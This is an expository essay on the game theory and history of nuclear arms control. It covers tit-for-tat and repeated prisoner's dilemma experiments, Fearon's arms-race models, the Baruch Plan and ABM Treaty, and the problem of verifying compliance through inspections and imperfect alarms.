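In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) reports that tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, had the highest total score. The eight programs that never defected first, or did so only in the last few moves, took the top eight places. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries, many from readers of computer magazines, and tit-for-tat won again.

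Tit-for-tat won both tournaments without ever outscoring an opponent in a match, since it arms alone only after the other side has done so. It won because it reached mutual restraint with many different programs. But its success also depended on which other programs entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two violations in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. In the second it finished 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single violations.

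Axelrod's programs always knew what their opponents had done. Oye argues that reciprocity between states likewise requires a government to be able to tell whether its rival is cooperating, and to respond in kind. Under tit-for-tat, a single mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose that A restrains but B's intelligence service wrongly reports that A has armed. B retaliates, A retaliates in turn, and the two alternate in arming until another mistake either restores mutual restraint or leaves both sides arming. If mistakes keep happening at random, however rarely, the pair will in the long run spend a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the table. Each state then averages 2.25, compared with the 3 it would get from steady mutual restraint.

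Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane thought something like this had happened to détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s. They believed it collapsed partly because each side concluded that the other was exploiting its restraint.

Crescenzi and colleagues describe two fixes for tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat overlooks some violations at random, which eventually ends a cycle of retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod added both to the entries from the second tournament and reversed 1 per cent of all moves. The generous version did best at that error rate, but the contrite version overtook it when mistakes were more frequent or when successful programs were allowed to multiply.

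The generous version may be more useful for arms control, because contrition helps only when a state knows it has made a mistake. It does not help when a state is falsely accused. However, if a state overlooks too many violations, its rival gains by cheating once and then making amends. With the standard payoffs, the limit is one violation in three if the rival is perfectly patient, and about one in four if the rival's δ is 0.9.

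### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters create an uncertain ending by having a computer decide at random after each round whether there will be another. The chance of another round serves as δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 studies, most of which used this method, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Most subjects played several games against different partners. In the first round of their seventh game, they chose restraint 14 per cent of the time if δ was below the grim-trigger threshold and 49 per cent of the time if it was above, so exceeding the threshold made restraint more likely but did not guarantee it.

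Confidence in the other player explains some of the rest. In some experiments, restraint was the better choice even for a player who saw only an even chance that the partner was following a grim trigger. (With the standard payoffs, this requires a δ of at least 0.6.) By the fifteenth game, subjects in these experiments opened with restraint 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the others. In one experiment with δ = 0.75, well above its grim-trigger threshold of 1/2, a player who restrained alone lost eight times as much, relative to mutual arming, as each player would have gained from mutual restraint. Players there needed to be 80 per cent sure that the partner was following a grim trigger before restraint was worthwhile, and very few restrained. This fits Jervis's view that fear of S drives the security dilemma, though S does not appear in the grim-trigger formula.

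The chance of another round affected experienced players much more than new ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, with the payoffs of one early experiment, raising that chance from about 10 to about 90 per cent would increase restraint in the opening round by some 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Leaders don't get that kind of practice, so the first game may be the better guide to how they behave, although they have advisers and some knowledge of history.

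Whether players know when the game will end also matters. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found significantly more restraint in games that ended at random than in games of a known length. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment on contributions to a common fund that found no such difference overall, although contributions fell further by the last round when people knew it was coming.

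Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added mistakes to repeated play in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. They had 384 people at Harvard play games in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. In the main experiments, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. Players chose restraint 49 to 61 per cent of the time when the payoffs made it a possible equilibrium, and 32 per cent of the time when the payoffs did not.

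With the payoffs most favourable to restraint, the experimenters also varied the rate of mistakes:

| Share of moves reversed | Restraint in all rounds | Restraint straight after the partner's first violation | Return to restraint after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became more lenient when they knew that a violation might be an accident, and many later gave this as their reason for overlooking the first one. Few played strict tit-for-tat. More used tit-for-two-tats, or a grim trigger that took effect only after two or three violations. When one move in 16 was a mistake, this leniency was enough to keep restraint about as common as it was without mistakes. When one move in eight was a mistake, it was not enough, and the estimated share of players who always armed rose from 5 to 23 per cent. FORRT's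 replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication of the study, which succeeded.

Players in these games risked little by being lenient. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and players took 1.3 seconds on average to decide. A government that lets a first violation pass may risk far more. Both players also saw the same record of moves, so they could not disagree about what had happened, whereas Washington and Moscow did disagree about this over détente.

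### Whether the superpowers reciprocated

Political scientists use event data to look for reciprocity between real rivals. They score each reported act of one state towards another, such as a threat or an agreement, by how hostile or cooperative it was, then test whether one state's scores help predict the other's.

The results for the Cold War are mixed. Several studies in the 1970s found no reciprocity. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Michael Ward found in 1982 that the superpowers answered cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility, though hostile exchanges were more routine. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) studied the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, and found that all three reciprocated and that their relations improved by "two steps forward, one step back". None of the three became more cooperative in response to hostility.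 Goldstein and Freeman also predicted no return to major hostility, but later relations among Washington, Moscow and Beijing have not matched that prediction.

In the same year, Sheen Rajmaira and Ward reached a different result, finding little sign that the three powers responded to each other's latest moves. Each mostly carried on as before, and relations drifted back towards their usual level after a crisis. This could mean that reciprocity works slowly, or that habit explains most of what looks like reciprocity. In 1995 Goldstein also found strong habit and weak reciprocity between the United States and China, with each side only partly matching the other's actions. Goldstein calculated that partial retaliation deters nearly as well as full retaliation if governments care enough about the future.

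Whether a study detects reciprocity depends heavily on the period it uses. Yearly totals can hide a quick exchange of hostile acts, while a week or a month may be too short for a foreign ministry to change course. A single estimate for the whole Cold War can also hide a change in behaviour partway through. *Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet Foreign Policy* (Ward and Rajmaira, 1992) found a marked shift in the two countries' behaviour after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Using newer and more detailed data, *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) found reciprocity between many pairs of countries, where earlier work had detected it in only a few.

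These studies are better evidence about diplomacy than about weapons. A scale that combines speeches, visits, trade deals and troop movements can show that two governments returned each other's gestures even if both kept building missiles.

### Tit-for-tat at the negotiating table

Axelrod recommended tit-for-tat to policymakers, and Bunn and Payne (1988), in *Tit-for-tat and the negotiation of nuclear arms control*, considered whether it could be used to negotiate treaties. Fearon treats the repeated game as a model of enforcing a treaty, not of bargaining over one. Once a treaty exists, both sides know roughly what counts as a violation and can respond in kind, but during the talks there is no agreed text to violate. If one side offers to scrap a hundred land-based missiles and the other has most of its warheads on submarines, tit-for-tat does not specify what an equal concession would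 be. A patient government can also reject an offer and wait for a better one without cheating.

Tit-for-tat also can't produce a treaty that one side doesn't want. In May 1955 American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that Washington did not favour an agreement at the time. The game was therefore a deadlock, which Soviet concessions could not have broken merely by inviting concessions in return. Crescenzi and colleagues report that George Downs and two co-authors thought linking arms limits to another issue might work where repetition could not. For instance, if a government loses a little by limiting its arms, its rival could compensate it with a concession on trade.

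Evangelista also objects that tit-for-tat treats each state as a single player and so leaves out domestic pressure to arm. A rival's concession may help officials who want a treaty, but it may also help those who argue that their own buildup produced it.

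## When a secret lead could decide a war

The threat of retaliation deters a cheater only if the victim can still retaliate. To study cases in which the victim can't, Fearon replaced the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a model in which weapons last from one period to the next and either state can attack with them.

### Building until a head start no longer helps

In each period, two states each receive resources v and decide whether to spend c on one more unit of arms. After seeing what the other has built, each decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, where m is greater than 1. The loser gets nothing, while the winner takes it over and receives v(1 + β) in every later period, where β reflects both the value of the conquest and the cost of the fighting.

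Suppose the two states have agreed to hold no weapons at all, with v = 1, c = 0.5, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. A state that keeps the agreement gets 1 in every period, for a total of 10. A state that secretly builds one unit gets 0.5 now and 1.8 in every later period, for a total of 16.7. Patience supports restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes cheating more tempting, because a patient state puts more weight on the future benefits of conquest. With the same v, c and β, cheating yields more than keeping the agreement whenever δ is above about 0.38.

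The same temptation exists at any equal level of arms, a, at which one extra unit is enough to win, meaning that a + 1 is at least ma. This holds when a is no more than 1/(m − 1), so both states build until they reach the smallest whole number above 1/(m − 1).

| Advantage the attacker needs (m) | Level at which both stop | Ratio if one side then builds another unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
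| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.09 |

If m is 3, the defence has a fair advantage and one unit each is enough for safety. If m is 1.1, the offence is so strong that a slight lead wins, so the two states need eleven units each for the same safety, and at m = 1 they would never stop buying.

A "unit" here means the number of weapons a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so the result also depends on the detection lag. Suppose m is 1.5 and a state can add 100 missiles within the lag. Both sides then stop at 300. If better monitoring halves the lag, a unit is only 50 missiles and both can stop at 150. Monitoring therefore helps catch cheating and also lowers the number of weapons each side needs to be safe from a breakout, a rapid buildup beyond the agreed limits before the other side can respond.

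A gap of one unit also matters less at higher levels. If m is again 1.5, a state with two units will very probably attack a rival with one or extort concessions from it. A state with five units can't yet beat a rival with four, and the rival will almost certainly catch up if arms are cheap or the states are patient.

### When the race itself is a reason for war

Fearon also considers a version in which the larger force doesn't always win. The odds of victory are the ratio of the two forces raised to the power n, so a state with twice its rival's arms wins two times in three if n = 1 and four times in five if n = 2. With the same payoffs as before, the stable level is three units each if n = 1 and six if n = 2.

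In the second case, the states fight immediately instead of racing to six units. Building six units would give each an average payoff of 0.77 per period, while fighting immediately, with an even chance of winning, is worth 0.86. In the first case, racing to three units is slightly better than fighting, at 0.865 against 0.860. In this model, the prospect of an expensive buildup can cause war between equal states, but the buildup itself doesn't.

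If only one of the two states wants territory, however, the state that wants only safety usually builds first and its rival gives up. In Fearon's five examples, this happens at the outset with a probability of 97 to 99 per cent. A larger arsenal is therefore poor evidence of aggressive aims. But if both states arm in the first round, the chance of eventual war rises, to 46 per cent in one example.

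Arms control therefore has a smaller role here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. No agreement can hold the two states below the stable level, because each could win a war by cheating. They may still need an agreement to come down from a higher level, because a state that reduces alone can make itself worth attacking. Suppose n = 1, each has four units that are costly to maintain, and three each would now be enough. If A alone goes down to three, B has a 57 per cent chance of winning a war, and with β = 0.8 an attack is worthwhile at anything above 56 per cent. If both go down to three, B would have to buy a fourth unit to get the same 57 per cent chance, and with that extra cost an attack would be worthwhile only if its chance were at least 59 per cent.

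The model makes conquest unusually attractive. A winner with β = 0.8 nearly doubles its resources after allowing for the cost of the war. If β were below about 0.06 in the first example, neither state would build even one unit to conquer an unarmed neighbour, and zero arms would be stable. The ordinary repeated game is still a reasonable guide when a violation would be expensive or embarrassing for the victim but couldn't decide a war.

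### The war constraint

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a later model in which a stronger state also gets better terms in disputes that never lead to war. Each state therefore has a reason to arm even if it plans no attack. The two can agree to arm less, but only down to the point at which an attack would become worthwhile. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

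The constraint tightens as states arm. Weapons bought for deterrence leave a state with less to spend on everything else, so peace is worth less to it relative to war. Its rival then needs more weapons to deter it, which lowers the value of peace for the rival too. Both states in this model spend more than they would like even though they know each other's aims perfectly, unlike in the usual account of the security dilemma, where states arm because they are unsure of each other's aims.

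A condition in the 2011 draft suggests how strong this feedback can be. In the example where both states could stop at three units, adding a yearly upkeep cost of 1 per cent of a state's resources per unit means that each needs four. At 1.4 per cent, each needs five. At 1.5 per cent, no equal level is stable, because a small arsenal invites attack and a large one is such a burden that each side would rather gamble on a war that would end the need for it.

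*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) extends the analysis to states that are less than perfectly patient. This matters for applying it to real governments, which must consider elections and budgets.

### Weapons not yet invented

Both of Fearon's models keep military technology fixed, but rivals also have to think about weapons that nobody has built yet. In 1986, the political scientist Stephen Majeski studied how the prospect of innovation affects cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The effect depends on which payoffs rivals expect the innovation to change.

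Suppose that each year, with probability x, someone invents a weapon so tempting that restraint collapses and both sides arm from then on. A state then has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. With the standard payoffs, a grim trigger sustains restraint only if δ(1 − x) is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, restraint can survive a yearly risk of up to 44 per cent, but if δ is 0.6, only about 17 per cent.

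An invention that made a mutual buildup much more dangerous would have the opposite effect. If P fell from 1 to −3, with S lower still, the threshold for δ would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, because both sides would be more afraid of losing the agreement.

The two sides may also disagree about who will get the new weapon first. A state that expects to be first may be happy to limit existing weapons while it continues its research. Its rival may want to limit the research as well, which is much harder to monitor.

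### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and nobody else had any. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had reported that inspectors alone could not prevent a secret bomb programme, because atomic power and weapons required much of the same work. It proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The plants would be spread among different countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and could seize their own.

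Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. His version added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and take up controls afterwards.

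Zero is the most dangerous level of weapons in Fearon's model, whatever the value of m. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times as many weapons as the defender. If each side has 1,000, a cheat has to hide 500 more, and if each side has ten, it has to hide five. If neither side has any, a single hidden weapon gives the cheat a monopoly. A real state couldn't conquer the Soviet Union or the United States with one bomb, but in 1946 even a handful would have been a powerful means of coercion.

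Each proposal left one side exposed during disarmament. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after giving up those bombs, the Americans would have known how to make more, and so could have rearmed faster than anyone else. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether Moscow was building its own. Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others couldn't arm.

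Cheating would have mattered less under an agreement allowing small, equal arsenals than under a total ban, but the Soviet Union had no bombs and the United States wasn't going to help it build them. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

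The failure has other possible explanations besides the danger of a hidden bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may never have intended to stop it, in which case the game was a deadlock. Soviet leaders also had reasons unrelated to cheating for keeping foreign inspectors out. Still, even if both sides had wanted the plan to work, it is hard to think of an order of steps that would have been safe for both.

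### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles because such defences can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack can destroy 800 of the other side's. A defence that can stop 150 warheads is nearly useless against all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first, the defence faces only the remaining 200 and can stop three-quarters of them. If both sides have such a defence, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first in a crisis, and so has reason to strike first itself.

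In terms of Fearon's model, the treaty was an attempt to keep m high. It made it harder for either side to gain from using its missiles first, but didn't reduce their number. A separate agreement, SALT I, froze the number of launchers.

Not everyone in Washington supported it for this reason. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) traces the American position to a bargain between officials who wanted opposite things. The Secretary of State and the head of the arms control agency thought missile defences were dangerous and wanted as few as possible. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually give the United States a much better system than the Soviets could build. They planned a twelve-site system called Safeguard.

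Congress changed Laird and Packard's minds. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase of Safeguard only when the Vice President broke a 50–50 tie. The two men concluded that Congress would pay for two sites at most, and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number. They feared that without a treaty the Soviet Union would build while the United States did not. In April 1970 the Americans proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted the principle at once.

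When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The American negotiators lowered their demand to two to one, but the Soviets insisted on equality, and the treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one.

A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test of a component would have been a violation. According to Maurer, Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. The negotiators then had to define what counted as a component, down to the power of radars. Small-scale cheating was less dangerous here than it would have been under the Baruch Plan, since a dozen hidden interceptors would have done little against an attack by hundreds of warheads. The greater danger was a breakout, and limits on the large radars, which took years to build, helped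 give each side plenty of warning.

The treaty also did not restrict research short of testing, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The Soviet negotiators thought the withdrawal clause unnecessary. Pentagon officials wanted it because they saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defences until American technology was ready.

By the late 1990s many of their successors thought it was. They also worried about smaller states with a few missiles, against which even a thin defence might work. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty, and Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect the following June. Neither tit-for-tat nor a grim trigger explains this ending well, because the United States was not punishing a Russian violation. It left, as the treaty permitted, because its own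 payoffs had changed. Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural result of the original bargain rather than a betrayal of it.

The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had milder immediate consequences than many of the treaty's supporters had feared. Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 the two countries signed a treaty to reduce their deployed warheads. The United States built only a few dozen long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack. In 2018, however, Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, since Soviet engineers had worked on similar ideas while the treaty was in force. Current American missile-defence plans have revived the dispute on a larger scale.

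### Whether large arsenals make cheating matter less

Many supporters of arms control conclude from this reasoning that an agreement can tolerate imperfect monitoring once each side has hundreds of warheads that would survive an attack, because a few dozen hidden ones can't change the outcome of a war. Jervis became one of the best-known defenders of the underlying view that nuclear superiority is of little use against a rival that can still retaliate.

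Accuracy matters as well as the number of weapons. Suppose a state has 200 missiles in silos, and its rival aims two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 50 missiles survive. If better guidance raises that chance to 80 per cent, about eight survive. If the rival instead keeps the old guidance and secretly adds 100 warheads, about 38 survive. The gain in accuracy, which is hard to see from outside, matters much more here than a large violation of the limits on numbers.

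Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that something like this has been happening. ("Counterforce" means attacking the other side's weapons rather than its cities.) In their view, accurate missiles have made silos more vulnerable, and better sensors have made mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. An arsenal that kept a state safe twenty years ago may no longer be enough, even if the state's rival has kept every agreement. In Fearon's terms, m has fallen, so the level at which both can safely stop has risen.

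But an attacker would have to be confident of destroying nearly everything at the first attempt, without having practised on a real enemy. Even the eight missiles left in the example could destroy eight cities, and submarines at sea might carry many more warheads. A state can also respond to better sensors by moving its missiles more often or using decoys. Counterforce is a greater threat to states with small arsenals or easily tracked submarines than to Russia or the United States.

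Superiority might still help a state get its way in a crisis without a war. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), studied 52 pairs of opponents in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its aims. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, covered more than 200 threats by states with and without nuclear weapons and found that nuclear states were no more successful than others at forcing an opponent to give something up. The two results can both be true, because Kroenig counted successful defence of the status quo as well as successful demands. Neither is very secure, since there have been few nuclear crises and the same countries, above all the United States, appear in many of them.

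Leaders have often behaved as though margins mattered. Maurer quotes a 1969 memorandum in which Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's National Security Adviser, hoped an agreement would preserve equality "at worst" and an American edge "at best". Kissinger thought an edge would strengthen a president's resolve in a crisis. If a government believes this, a small violation by its rival will alarm it even when enough of its own weapons would survive to destroy the rival many times over.

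## Detecting violations

Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss from punishment, exceeds the gain from cheating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a state that secretly arms for one period gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If its rival finds out and arms forever, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss worth 18 today at δ = 0.9. A one-in-nine chance of discovery is enough to deter it. At δ = 0.6, the loss is only 3, and the chance has to be two in three.

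Monitoring can also make cheating harder and less worthwhile. As Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a government may have to build or alter facilities to hide weapons, and may then be less sure of the weapons' military value. But the threat of punishment must also be believable to deter cheating. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought Washington would not respond to a Soviet violation even if it found one, because it lacked either the weapons or the will. If Moscow had thought so too, better monitoring would not have deterred it.

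### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can rarely go everywhere. If k of N sites hide a violation and inspectors visit n sites at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit misses.

In the early 1960s the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a ban on nuclear tests. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the idea was to sample a fifth of the tremors that seismologists couldn't identify, which implies about 100 a year. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections and the Soviets were offering two or three. The chance of finding at least one secret test would have been:

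| Inspections a year | 1 secret test | 5 secret tests | 10 secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |

A single test was fairly likely to escape detection even with 20 inspections, but a government developing a new weapon would probably want to run several. If it ran five, three inspections would be enough to pass the one-in-nine threshold above. The table assumes, however, that every test shows up as a tremor and that a visit to the right place always yields proof. Inspectors could improve their chances by picking the most suspicious tremors, and a cheating government could reduce those chances by testing in an earthquake zone.

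An annual quota of inspections creates a further problem, because an inspection used on one tremor cannot deter a test later in the year. Melvin Dresher, who had helped devise the prisoner's dilemma experiment at RAND, was one of several game theorists who worked on this problem during the test-ban talks. Another, Michael Maschler, showed that the inspecting side gains by publicly committing to a strategy in advance.

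### False alarms

Monitoring often produces inconclusive evidence. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) therefore rates a monitoring system by how likely it is to lead to an accusation when the other side has cheated, and how likely it is to do so when the other side has complied. The second measure is needed because a government could catch every violation by accusing its rival every year, but no treaty would survive those accusations.

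Two analysts can reason correctly from the same alarm and reach different conclusions if they began with different estimates of how likely cheating was. Suppose an alarm goes off 90 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. After an alarm, an analyst who had put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent should raise it to 32 per cent, while one who had put it at 50 per cent should raise it to 90 per cent.

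A more sensitive alarm can make an agreement less stable. Suppose that only B can cheat in secret, and that A arms for ever the first time its alarm goes off. Let h be the yearly chance of an alarm if B cheats and f the yearly chance if B complies. With the standard payoffs, B has no reason to cheat only if

h − 2f ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.11. An alarm that catches half of all violations and gives a false warning in one year out of 20 gives a left-hand side of 0.4, which easily meets the condition. If A makes the alarm so sensitive that it catches 95 per cent of violations but gives a false warning in 45 per cent of years, the left-hand side falls to 0.05 and B does better by cheating. B expects A to punish it soon whether or not it cheats, so it has little to lose by cheating. Even if B complied, the agreement would last only about two years on average, compared with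 20 under the less sensitive alarm.

Steven Brams, Morton Davis and Philip Straffin studied a related problem in *The Geometry of the Arms Race* (1979). In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side tries to detect the other's choice and shows restraint only if it detects restraint. With the standard payoffs and equally good detection on both sides, this rule works if each side detects the other's choice correctly at least 63 per cent of the time. A state gains when its rival's detection improves, because a rival that mistakes restraint for arming will arm in response.

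Monitoring that catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms also has some odd effects. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found that the better the technology, the less often governments will use it. In one of O'Neill's examples, an improved alarm catches 46 per cent of violations instead of 44 and cuts false alarms from 20 per cent to 10. Yet the probability of cheating rises slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new alarm is most useful to a government that is slow to accuse, so the government becomes more cautious about accusing, and its rival takes advantage. Both sides still prefer the new alarm because they lose fewer agreements to mistakes.

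### Finding violations in time

Since no government can detect everything, American officials have usually asked whether they would detect a dangerous violation soon enough. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the definition of this standard that the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze gave the Senate: if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to find out in time to respond and deny it the benefit.

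Suppose that a rival can hide 50 missiles a year and that 300 hidden missiles would be dangerous. Monitors then have six years to detect the violation. If they have a 20 per cent chance of detecting it each year, they have a 74 per cent chance of doing so in time. If 50 hidden missiles would be dangerous, they have only one year and a 20 per cent chance. Whether satellites can monitor a treaty adequately therefore depends partly on how many hidden missiles would be dangerous.

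In the 1970s American officials called a treaty that met this standard "adequately verifiable". Reagan's officials thought the standard too weak. They believed that Moscow would break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring these violations would hurt Washington politically. They asked for "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* took to mean emphasizing on-site inspections. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should reveal "patterns of marginal violations". Woolf finds that the two standards were much the same when officials were defending their own treaty.

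The critics had a point, because a small violation may show that a rival is willing to commit a larger one. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that a treaty whose violations nobody can detect may be worse than none, since it tempts one side to cheat while the other relaxes. But a government that pursues every discrepancy will raise more false alarms. Opponents of arms control can also ask for certainty because they know that no treaty can provide it. In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the physicist Allan Krass gives the example of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Other analysts thought such a ban highly verifiable, and many of the officials involved opposed any ban on these weapons.

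### The test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the equivalent of a thousand tonnes of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. After a last rush of tests, all three powers stopped that autumn and began talks on a permanent ban.

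Nobody built the control posts, and the moratorium had no inspections. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) records that it still held for nearly three years. American officials worried that Moscow was testing in secret, but the Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a public announcement on 30 August 1961. Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week, and the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Better detection would not have saved the moratorium. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that his country had resumed testing because the Americans were ahead in weapons development, and the American military had also wanted to resume.

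The talks on a full test ban, meanwhile, had turned into an argument about how many inspections to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviets countered an American suggestion of 20 with three, and in November 1961 they withdrew that offer, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the misunderstanding to a conversation, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted afterwards that he had said eight to ten. Washington later came down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether.

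By the figures in the table, increasing inspections from three to seven would have raised the chance of catching a series of five tests from 14 to 31 per cent. That is a real gain, but it hardly seems worth losing the treaty for. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. But the two sides had also failed to agree on how inspections would work, Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing regardless of the number of inspections.

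On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside. The treaty ended the fallout from the superpowers' atmospheric tests but did not slow their weapons programmes much, because they moved their tests underground. Underground tests were left out of the ban largely because they were harder to detect. This fits Fearon's suspicion that anyone who looks only at existing treaties will underestimate how much the risk of cheating hinders agreement.

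Underground testing later produced a false alarm. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to a limit of 150 kilotons, and American officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions from the tremors they caused. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries tremors better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, and the officials did not allow enough for this. Suppose a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to seismic magnitude. Analysts who overlook a magnitude difference of 0.2 between the sites will read a legal 150-kiloton test as about 280 kilotons.

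Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalls that in 1987 the agencies split three to three on whether the Soviets had probably cheated. Reagan broke the tie by charging them with a "likely" violation. The next year American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet site, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. Hafemeister believes the charge was partly a way to resist Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban.

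### Silos, radars and missiles

By 1972 satellites could photograph missile silos, which take a long time to dig and cannot move. In the SALT I agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other's compliance by "national technical means", meaning satellites, radars and other equipment that a state operates without the other's help. They promised not to interfere with this equipment or hide weapons from it, though they did not specify what counted as hiding. The agreements limited launchers because counting warheads would have required inspectors, whom Moscow refused to admit. Both sides could therefore put more warheads on each missile.

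Satellites also found the clearest Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty. To keep early-warning radars from guiding a nationwide missile defence, the treaty allowed new ones only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In the early 1980s the United States spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, say that Soviet officials had chosen the site for convenience. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Three members of Congress who visited in 1987 doubted this, but largely agreed that it would be a poor radar for missile defence.

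The radar hardly mattered by Nitze's standard, and Washington did not need to change its forces in response. It pursued the case anyway, telling Moscow that the Senate might reject START, the next treaty on long-range missiles, if the radar stayed. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it. The United States had threatened the loss of a future agreement instead of arming or leaving the existing treaty, and this worked because Gorbachev wanted that agreement.

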